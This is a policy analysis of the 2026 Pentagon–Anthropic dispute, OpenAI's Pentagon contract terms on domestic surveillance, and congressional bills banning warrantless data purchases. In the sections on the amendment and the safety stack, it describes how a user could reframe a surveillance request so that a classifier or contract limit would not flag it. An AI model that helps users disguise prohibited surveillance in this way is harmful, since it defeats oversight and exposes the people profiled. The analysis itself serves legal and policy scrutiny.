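In the memo that justified calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael wrote that the risk grew when the company insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. His objection fits poorly with the Pentagon's claim that mass surveillance was already illegal, but he may have been thinking of Anthropic's terms on autonomous weapons.

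On February 28, OpenAI published part of its first agreement with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but intelligence work involving private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules. The Pentagon also could not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

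This wording gave the Pentagon several grounds to argue that the Denver purchase was allowed. Intelligence agencies consider purchased records publicly available, so the Pentagon could deny that the records were "private information". It could also argue that its monitoring was not "unconstrained", because its own manual sets constraints. And agencies already believed that the listed authorities let them buy the data.

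Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, nevertheless wrote that the Pentagon had not asked for help analyzing bulk data from brokers and that "our agreement does not permit it", according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". But the Pentagon had already told Wyden in writing that its agencies bought location data from US phones, so it evidently thought it had the authority.

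OpenAI researcher Noam Brown later conceded that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance (quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*).

OpenAI also said that the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon therefore could not loosen the limits by changing its policies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told Beatrice Nolan for *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that he saw nothing in the published text that would prevent such changes. The text gives a specific date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for its surveillance rules. Even if the contract did hold the Pentagon to today's surveillance rules, those rules already let agencies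 buy location data.

### The amendment of March 2

After the public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their contract. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws", names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA, and forbids the Pentagon to "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon agrees that this ban covers deliberately tracking or monitoring such people, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

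The mention of commercially acquired data is the biggest improvement. The original contract mentioned only "private information", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Axios. The phrase "procurement or use" covers analysis as well as buying, so the limit would still apply if the Pentagon analyzed data that another agency had bought. "Identifiable" should also cover a file that labels phones with codes, because an AI agent in the Swiss experiment could often name the phones' owners.

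The amendment also leaves out the word "mass". Read literally, it forbids using the system to monitor even one American, which is stricter than what Anthropic asked for.

That makes the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", more important. They could mean that the ban agrees with existing law, or that it goes only as far as existing law does, in which case it adds very little. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) leans toward the second reading, under which the Pentagon decides what the limit means by interpreting the laws it refers to.

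The Pentagon could defend that reading by pointing out that a literal ban would stop it from using the system to monitor an American spying for a foreign government, even with a court order. But that reading would give the sentence about purchased data almost no effect, since the listed laws mostly don't restrict such purchases. Courts generally try not to read a contract in a way that makes part of it pointless, so OpenAI would have a good argument too.

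The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create another problem. In a brief supporting Anthropic, filed in March with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and CDT described how agencies use such words. According to the brief, agencies acquire huge datasets and say they are looking for foreigners' information. They know the data will include Americans' information too, but they treat those records as unintentionally collected, and often keep and search them anyway.

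The published text doesn't define "domestic surveillance" or specify how to treat Americans' information that turns up during other work. If a military analyst had a model search a worldwide location file for foreign agents, and the model profiled 5,000 Americans along the way, the Pentagon could say that it hadn't intentionally used the model to monitor Americans. Tillipman worries that the Pentagon's compliance could depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what the model does.

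The amendment covers "nationals" as well as US persons, which adds a small number of noncitizens, such as many people born in American Samoa. It generally doesn't cover students on visas or people in the country illegally. Location data doesn't show anyone's citizenship, and it's unclear whether the contract adopts the presumption in the Pentagon's manual that people in the United States are US persons.

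### The exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI quoted does not include this commitment, so it may be an assurance rather than a written term, but SiliconANGLE reported that Altman described it as a limit in the agreement.

The amended exclusion is clearer than an earlier version. Before the amendment, Mulligan said that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs most intelligence activities. But Nolan reported that some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work falls under Title 10, which governs the military. The agency could therefore have used OpenAI's models to analyze purchased data and called it Title 10 work. The amended exclusion applies to whole agencies, which should prevent this.

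The exclusion does not obviously apply to Special Operations Command, which bought the phone-tracking tool Locate X, or to Cyber Command, which bought internet traffic data. Both are military commands rather than intelligence agencies. For them, the limit on domestic surveillance matters more than the exclusion.

### A request to profile protesters

Suppose an officer at a military command buys a year of phone location data for Denver. She asks an AI model to find everyone who attended a protest, work out where they live, and list the other political meetings they go to.

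Anthropic's restriction has not been published in full, but it would almost certainly have prohibited this, because the officer would be profiling thousands of people in an American city without suspecting any of them individually. Her lawyers' opinion that the request was legal would have made no difference.

Under OpenAI's first agreement, those lawyers could probably have approved the request. They would have had to consider the First Amendment and any Pentagon rules that applied to her command, but the contract added little to those limits.

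The amended agreement appears to prohibit the request, because the officer is deliberately tracking people with purchased data and most of them are probably Americans. Her lawyers could still argue that the agreement bans only surveillance that is already illegal. Or she could ask the model to look for foreign agents at the protest instead. The model might search the same records and produce many of the same profiles, but she could then say that she wasn't intentionally monitoring Americans.

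The amended wording is close to what the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic three days earlier. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted it because OpenAI tied its limits to laws that the government interprets, whereas Anthropic reportedly wanted to enforce explicit prohibitions itself.

### Who would enforce the limit

If the officer sent her request anyway, OpenAI could not sue on behalf of the protesters for a violation of their Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the Pentagon had broken the contract. This is one advantage of putting existing law into a contract.

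But Tillipman doubts that this would stop the officer in time. Under a standard federal contract, a company usually has to keep working while it pursues a dispute, and it usually gets money if it wins. Under an other transaction agreement, the company has only the procedures it negotiated. OpenAI has not said which kind of agreement it signed.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the officer would already have her list. Termination also might not be possible. The Washington Post reported that the government would use its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

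OpenAI replies that it relies on technical safeguards and its own staff as well as the contract. Its models run in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it controls. The stack includes classifiers, programs that check how people use a model and can flag or block prohibited uses. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and its safety researchers are also involved.

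Anthropic had much less technical control than OpenAI. The version of Claude it supplied for national security work gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the system couldn't block anything. Anthropic's contract restriction was worded more strongly than OpenAI's, but it depended almost entirely on the Pentagon's honesty. Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's technical control may limit the Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic's contract terms would have.

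That depends on whether the safeguards would recognize the officer's request. She could upload a spreadsheet of codes, times and coordinates and ask which phones were in one place on Saturday and another on Tuesday. A classifier could detect that the places were in Denver, but not necessarily that there had been a protest, that the data came from a broker, or that the phones belonged to Americans. An OpenAI engineer who could see the request might notice, but secrecy rules may limit who can see what on a classified network.

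It is also unclear whether OpenAI could block a request that the Pentagon considered lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", and the published text doesn't specify which would prevail. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

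Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

Hegseth's main objection was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

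If that is accurate, it's a serious problem. A commander under attack may have only minutes to act and shouldn't have to wait for a company executive to answer the phone. Voters also can't remove the executive if they dislike the decision.

But the problem is much more serious for weapons than for surveillance of protesters, because such surveillance rarely needs approval within minutes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to control operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. Anthropic couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A supplier that refuses one kind of work doesn't prevent the military from doing it if another supplier will help.

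That last answer would be weaker if the military depended on one company's model or if every leading company refused. So far, the Pentagon has had little trouble finding other suppliers. The objection also applies to OpenAI, perhaps more strongly, since its safeguards might block a lawful request while a commander waits. Washington Technology's article notes the irony that the Pentagon apparently accepted OpenAI's safeguards after rejecting Anthropic's limits.

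Tillipman has a different objection to leaving these decisions to companies. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it without a public process. Altman announced the new surveillance terms in a post on X. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should set the rules. Amodei similarly thinks Congress should fix the gap in the law.

### Wyden's letter and the May deals

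On March 4, Wyden asked Amodei and the heads of three competitors whether they prohibited government customers from using their products to analyze commercial data such as location and browsing records. According to Bang and Gallagher, he wrote that the dispute seemed to be about practices that "may be technically legal" but violate privacy or threaten human rights.

This was a better question than asking whether the companies opposed mass surveillance, because it was about the specific data that agencies were buying. None of the four companies appears to have published a reply. OpenAI's amendment, two days earlier, partly addresses the question for the Pentagon but not for the FBI or ICE. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) later published letters asking AI companies about the "any lawful use" standard, with answers due by April 3. Those answers don't appear to be public either.

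On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have released the full contracts.

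OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its February terms to every AI company. It is unclear whether the other seven received those terms or the March amendment, or whether OpenAI's May agreement includes the limits the company announced in March. Without such limits, the officer in Denver could use any of these companies' models for her request if her lawyers approved it and the model didn't refuse.

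On July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the seven companies other than OpenAI. She requested copies of the contracts and asked whether they covered the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. She also asked whether they prohibited using the technology to support immigration enforcement, and what the companies' staff with security clearances could see of the military's requests. Her letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) set a July 20 deadline for replies, but none appear to be public.

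Warren wrote that the terms would let the administration use the technology for all lawful purposes, "including to conduct mass surveillance of Americans". Her claim assumes such surveillance is lawful, which the Pentagon has denied. But she is right that outsiders cannot check what protection the deals offer without seeing them.

Civilian agencies may get similar terms. In March, Tillipman reported that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, had proposed its own "any lawful" use clause. The draft would also prohibit AI systems from refusing an analysis because of the vendor's policies. A company selling to the FBI under that clause could find it hard to keep a limit on analyzing purchased data.

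### What the courts decided about Anthropic

The two courts that reviewed Anthropic's designation ruled on how the government treated the company, and neither is known to have ruled on whether mass surveillance is legal.

On August 27, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that Hegseth had misused the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models and was arguing mainly that it could not trust Anthropic.

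The court did not need to decide whether Amodei was right about surveillance law, because the First Amendment protects criticism of the government even when the critic is wrong. It also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier, so Anthropic's victory did not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's restriction.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 against Anthropic over the second designation, which relied on a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At oral argument in May, the two judges who later formed the majority focused on how unpredictable AI is. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg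 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 law or the Constitution. That holding concerns his power to exclude a supplier, not the government's power to surveil Americans. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* mentions no ruling on surveillance.

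In their March brief to the appeals court, the ACLU and CDT had argued that "all lawful uses" is no real limit, because no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. They also listed reasons ODNI had given why *Carpenter* might not apply to purchases. One was that intelligence work may be a "special need" exempt from the usual warrant rule. Another, much like Kerr's argument, was that the seller can consent, at least when the person the data describes is not there to object.

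They also warned that the government can decide in secret what is lawful. After the September 11 attacks, Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions approving an NSA warrantless wiretapping program. The public saw the opinions only years later, when their reasoning was widely rejected. An "all lawful purposes" clause signed in 2002 would have allowed the NSA to use a company's software for that program as long as the opinions stood.

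The brief makes a good case that a contract should name the uses it forbids. It does not show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude on purchased data, and the groups filed it before *Chatrie* strengthened people's claim to privacy in their location records. MLex (2026) reported that the ACLU and other groups made the same argument to the California court in June. Neither court had to resolve that argument to decide whether Hegseth had treated Anthropic lawfully.

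On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, and it appears not to have decided since. A rehearing could determine how safely a company can refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the court would not need to decide whether the Pentagon can buy and analyze Denver's phone records.

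## Bills to stop the government buying what it would need a warrant to demand

Amodei and Tillipman both think Congress should set the limits on AI surveillance, and Congress has had a bill on data purchases for years. The House passed that bill, the *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, on April 17, 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2026 some of the same lawmakers put a new version into a much larger bill, the Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. Either bill would stop the Defense Intelligence Agency from buying a year of phone locations for Denver. The bills differ on what agencies could do with data they already have, and neither has a section on AI.

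### What the 2024 bill would ban

The 2024 bill would close the gap in ECPA that lets agencies buy data through brokers. It would bar police and intelligence agencies from giving "anything of value", including a subscription fee, for location data, messages or customer records about people in the United States or US persons abroad. The ban would cover data that a company got from a communications provider or collected from someone's device or online account.

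The Tulsa woman's weather app collects her location from her phone, so the bill would cover her record no matter how many companies had resold it. The bill would also cover records without names if someone could combine them with other information to identify a person.

The ban would bind the intelligence agencies and federal, state and local police. Other agencies could still buy the data but could not pass it on to them. Courts could not admit evidence from an illegal purchase. That rule would matter a lot to the FBI, but less to an intelligence agency that does not plan to prosecute anyone.

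Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, added several exceptions during the House debate to reassure police. Agencies could still pay for public social media posts, public records, and background checks the person had agreed to in writing. They could also pay for data from license plate readers, which is a large exception because a company's cameras can log the cars parked near a rally. Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat who supported the bill, said his concerns about such police technologies were "fights for another day", according to the Congressional Record (2024).

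Some supporters made the bill sound narrower than it was. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said that if something "would otherwise require a warrant, you can't go buy it". But the bill also covered customer records that police can demand with a subpoena.

Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, proposed exempting any information that an agency "could lawfully access without a warrant". His amendment would have brought the bill closer to Jordan's description, but it might also have left very little of the bill, because agencies believe they can lawfully buy location data without a warrant. The bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, objected that the amendment would remove much of the bill's content, and the House passed the bill without it.

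The House passed the bill 219–199. A week earlier, a related proposal to require warrants for searching Americans' messages under Section 702 had failed there on a 212–212 tie. In July 2023 the House had added a ban on such purchases by the Pentagon to its version of the annual defense bill, but the final law left it out. Montana adopted its own version of the bill in 2025 with unanimous support, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *AB-667/ SB-679*, but the state law does not bind the Pentagon.

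### The case against a ban, and the reply

Opponents say the bill would deny investigators data that almost anyone else can get. John Rutherford, a Florida Republican and former sheriff, told the House that "the Chinese can access it," and that Google, Facebook and the cartels could too. He said that minutes matter in cases such as child abductions, and that he could think of dozens where his officers had used this kind of data to save lives.

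Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, named 11 police and prosecutors' groups that opposed the bill. He complained that it had no exception for police who buy stolen data to investigate hacking or identity theft. The text does bar agencies from buying customer data that someone got by breaking into an account or device. Turner also warned that officers serving a warrant would be "going in blind". The House later adopted Higgins's exceptions, which weaken that objection because police could still pay for public records and public posts.

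Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, replied that a company cannot put anyone in jail. Rutherford had already said that the police can't either without probable cause. But an official doesn't need probable cause to add someone to a watchlist or start asking questions about them. Clyde was particularly worried about gun owners, because brokers sell lists of people they call "shooting fanatics".

On China, Davidson pointed out that the House had voted a month earlier to ban sales of Americans' data to foreign adversaries. Even if resellers abroad got around such a ban, letting the FBI buy the data would not stop China from getting it.

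Rutherford's argument about emergencies is harder to answer because the 2024 bill has no emergency exception for purchases. Phone companies can already volunteer records when someone's life is in danger, and police can ask a judge for a warrant, but neither helps if a broker's app data is the only sign that a phone was near an abduction. Congress could fix this by adding a narrow exception for emergencies.

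Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said law enforcement claims that purchased data is most useful before officers can show probable cause. She saw this as a reason to pass the bill, since the Fourth Amendment exists to prevent searches at that stage. Rutherford also described officers using the data to find leads. Jacobs and Rutherford seem to agree on how police use the data but disagree about whether police should need a judge's permission first.

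A poll sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, found that 76% of Americans oppose letting the government force AI companies to provide unrestricted access to their technology for surveilling citizens, according to Common Dreams. This is a paraphrase of the question, and if the original used words such as "force" and "unrestricted", they probably increased opposition. The poll also seems to have been about disputes like Anthropic's, so it does not measure opinion on the FBI buying phone locations. The sponsor also supports the 2026 bill (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

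### What the 2026 bill adds

Wyden and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the 2026 bill on March 12, about two weeks after Trump's order against Anthropic. Davidson and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House. Wyden called warrantless purchases "particularly dangerous given the use of artificial intelligence" to comb through the data, as quoted in McDowell News' *A bipartisan team defends privacy rights*.

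For the FBI, ICE and other federal police, the new ban would cover nearly any data that someone could reasonably link to a person or their device. It would also cover "derived data", so the FBI could not pay a contractor to run a model on phone locations and hand over only a list of names. The bill exempts information people have made public, unless it is location data. It has no exception for license plate readers.

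State and local police could keep buying data, which addresses part of Rutherford's objection. They would generally have to report each year how much they spent, what kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people it covered, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). The FBI could not use their purchases to get around its own ban, because it could not receive or search data it could not legally buy.

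A separate part of the bill would forbid intelligence agencies to acquire a dataset that includes Americans' data, even for free. The exceptions include emergencies and datasets from which the agency cannot reasonably separate Americans' data. Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted a file of data from 50 million phones worldwide, 40,000 of them American. It could buy the file if nobody could reasonably remove the American data first, but it would have to make every reasonable effort to delete that data before using the file. The attorney general would write the procedures, so much of the rule's effect would depend on what the administration considered reasonable.

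The bill's rules on searches come closest to regulating AI. They apply to searches by "manual or automated means" of information that agencies gathered for foreign intelligence. Officials would generally need a warrant or similar court order to read results containing Americans' messages or other data that police would need a warrant to demand. After *Chatrie*, that should include phone locations. The bill makes exceptions for emergencies, consent and defense against cyberattacks. Agencies would have to log each search for information about Americans and, if software ran it, identify the employee who was its "proximate cause".

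The bill's definition of a search includes searches within a smaller set of messages that an agency has already pulled out. This definition would probably cover the filtering tools that the FISA court objected to five days after the senators introduced the bill. Federal police would also need a warrant to make a company hand over what someone had asked a chatbot.

The bill would also make it easier to sue over intelligence surveillance. A person could show the necessary harm by having a reasonable basis to believe that the surveillance had violated her rights, which is less than the Supreme Court required in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*.

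### A gun-rights rally in Denver

Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency pays a broker for a year of phone location data from Denver. An analyst then asks an AI model to identify everyone who attended a gun-rights rally at the state capitol and to describe where else they go.

Both bills would forbid the purchase. The 2026 bill's exception for data that an agency can't separate would be little help, since nearly every phone in the file is in the United States. Without the file, the analyst would have nothing to search, so a purchase ban can prevent this kind of AI analysis without mentioning AI.

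The bills differ on a file the agency already had when the law took effect. The 2024 bill would neither make the agency delete the file nor limit how analysts searched it. Under the 2026 bill, the search would need a significant foreign intelligence purpose, and the analyst could not look at the attendees' locations without court orders, which no judge could plausibly approve for thousands of people who weren't suspected of anything.

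The 2026 bill restricts officials' access to the information a search returns, but it is unclear whether the analyst would have accessed the location records if the model read them all and showed her only which churches and gun clubs the attendees had in common. A list of names would be an easier case, because it would reveal that each person had been at the rally.

Both bills also leave a gap for military commands that are neither police nor intelligence agencies, such as Special Operations Command. They would restrict such a command if it bought the file for foreign intelligence, but neither ban would clearly apply if it said it wanted the file to protect a nearby base. The Pentagon's TALON database, which ended up with reports on antiwar meetings, was also meant to protect military sites.

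In the table, "open" means only that the bill itself would not prevent the step. Another law or an agency's own rules still might.

| Step | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Intelligence Agency or FBI buys the Denver file | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Denver police buy it | Forbidden | Open, with yearly public reporting |
| A military command buys it to protect a base | Apparently open | Apparently open |
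| The FBI buys license plate records from near the rally | Open | Probably forbidden |
| A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst has a model search a file the agency already had | Open | Needs a foreign intelligence purpose, and usually court orders to see Americans' locations |
| The Defense Intelligence Agency collects public posts by people who attended | Open | Open |

Supporters disagree about whether stopping the purchases is enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) argues that Congress can limit the government's power without restricting AI, by closing loopholes that predate it. In a Guardian column reposted on QOSHE as *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* (2026), ACLU lawyers Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey call on Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act and also restrict how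 the government uses AI.

The foundation has a good point about phone locations, since banning a purchase is much simpler than defining which kinds of AI analysis count as surveillance. But a model could still identify many people at the rally from their public posts, so Gorski and Toomey are right that a purchase ban would not stop all AI surveillance.

### How the ban became tied to Section 702

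Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026, and the Trump administration wanted Congress to renew it without new limits. Supporters of a purchase ban therefore had a chance to attach the ban to a renewal the administration needed. The 2026 bill would do this, renewing Section 702 until April 2030. In April, Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, also proposed an amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), that shares some section headings with the 2024 bill.

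Jeramie Scott of EPIC linked the issue to AI, calling the Anthropic dispute a "fire alarm" and urging Congress to stop the purchases before renewing Section 702. But Republican leaders refused to allow floor votes on meaningful reforms, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) reports that in mid-April, Republican holdouts and Democrats in the House voted down an 18-month renewal without changes and a five-year renewal with some changes. Congress then passed a short extension to April 30. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate would not take it up. The next day both chambers agreed to another short extension, which the House approved 261–111, according to The Washington Times (2026). That extension lasted until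 June 12.

On June 5, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to defeat a procedural vote on renewing Section 702 of FISA, CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) blamed the Democrats and called for renewal without "harmful new restrictions".

Trump had meanwhile named Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. A post on Techdirt called him "entirely unqualified" and cited his appointment as another reason to limit the program. On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension and left for recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

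The lapse put less pressure on Congress than it might have, because the FISA court's most recent approval lets collection continue until March 2027. In October, Brown (2026) wrote in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* that she expected a vote after the November elections, before the new Congress begins. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have renewed Section 702 or voted on the 2026 bill. Any bill that has not passed by January 3 expires, and the new Congress would then have about ten weeks before the court's approval runs out.

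Congress could also renew Section 702 with new limits but without restricting data purchases. In April, the holdouts demanded at least that the FBI get a probable cause warrant before accessing Americans' information, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026). If Congress required that warrant only for messages collected under Section 702, it would protect Americans who write to foreign targets, but agencies could still buy phone location data.
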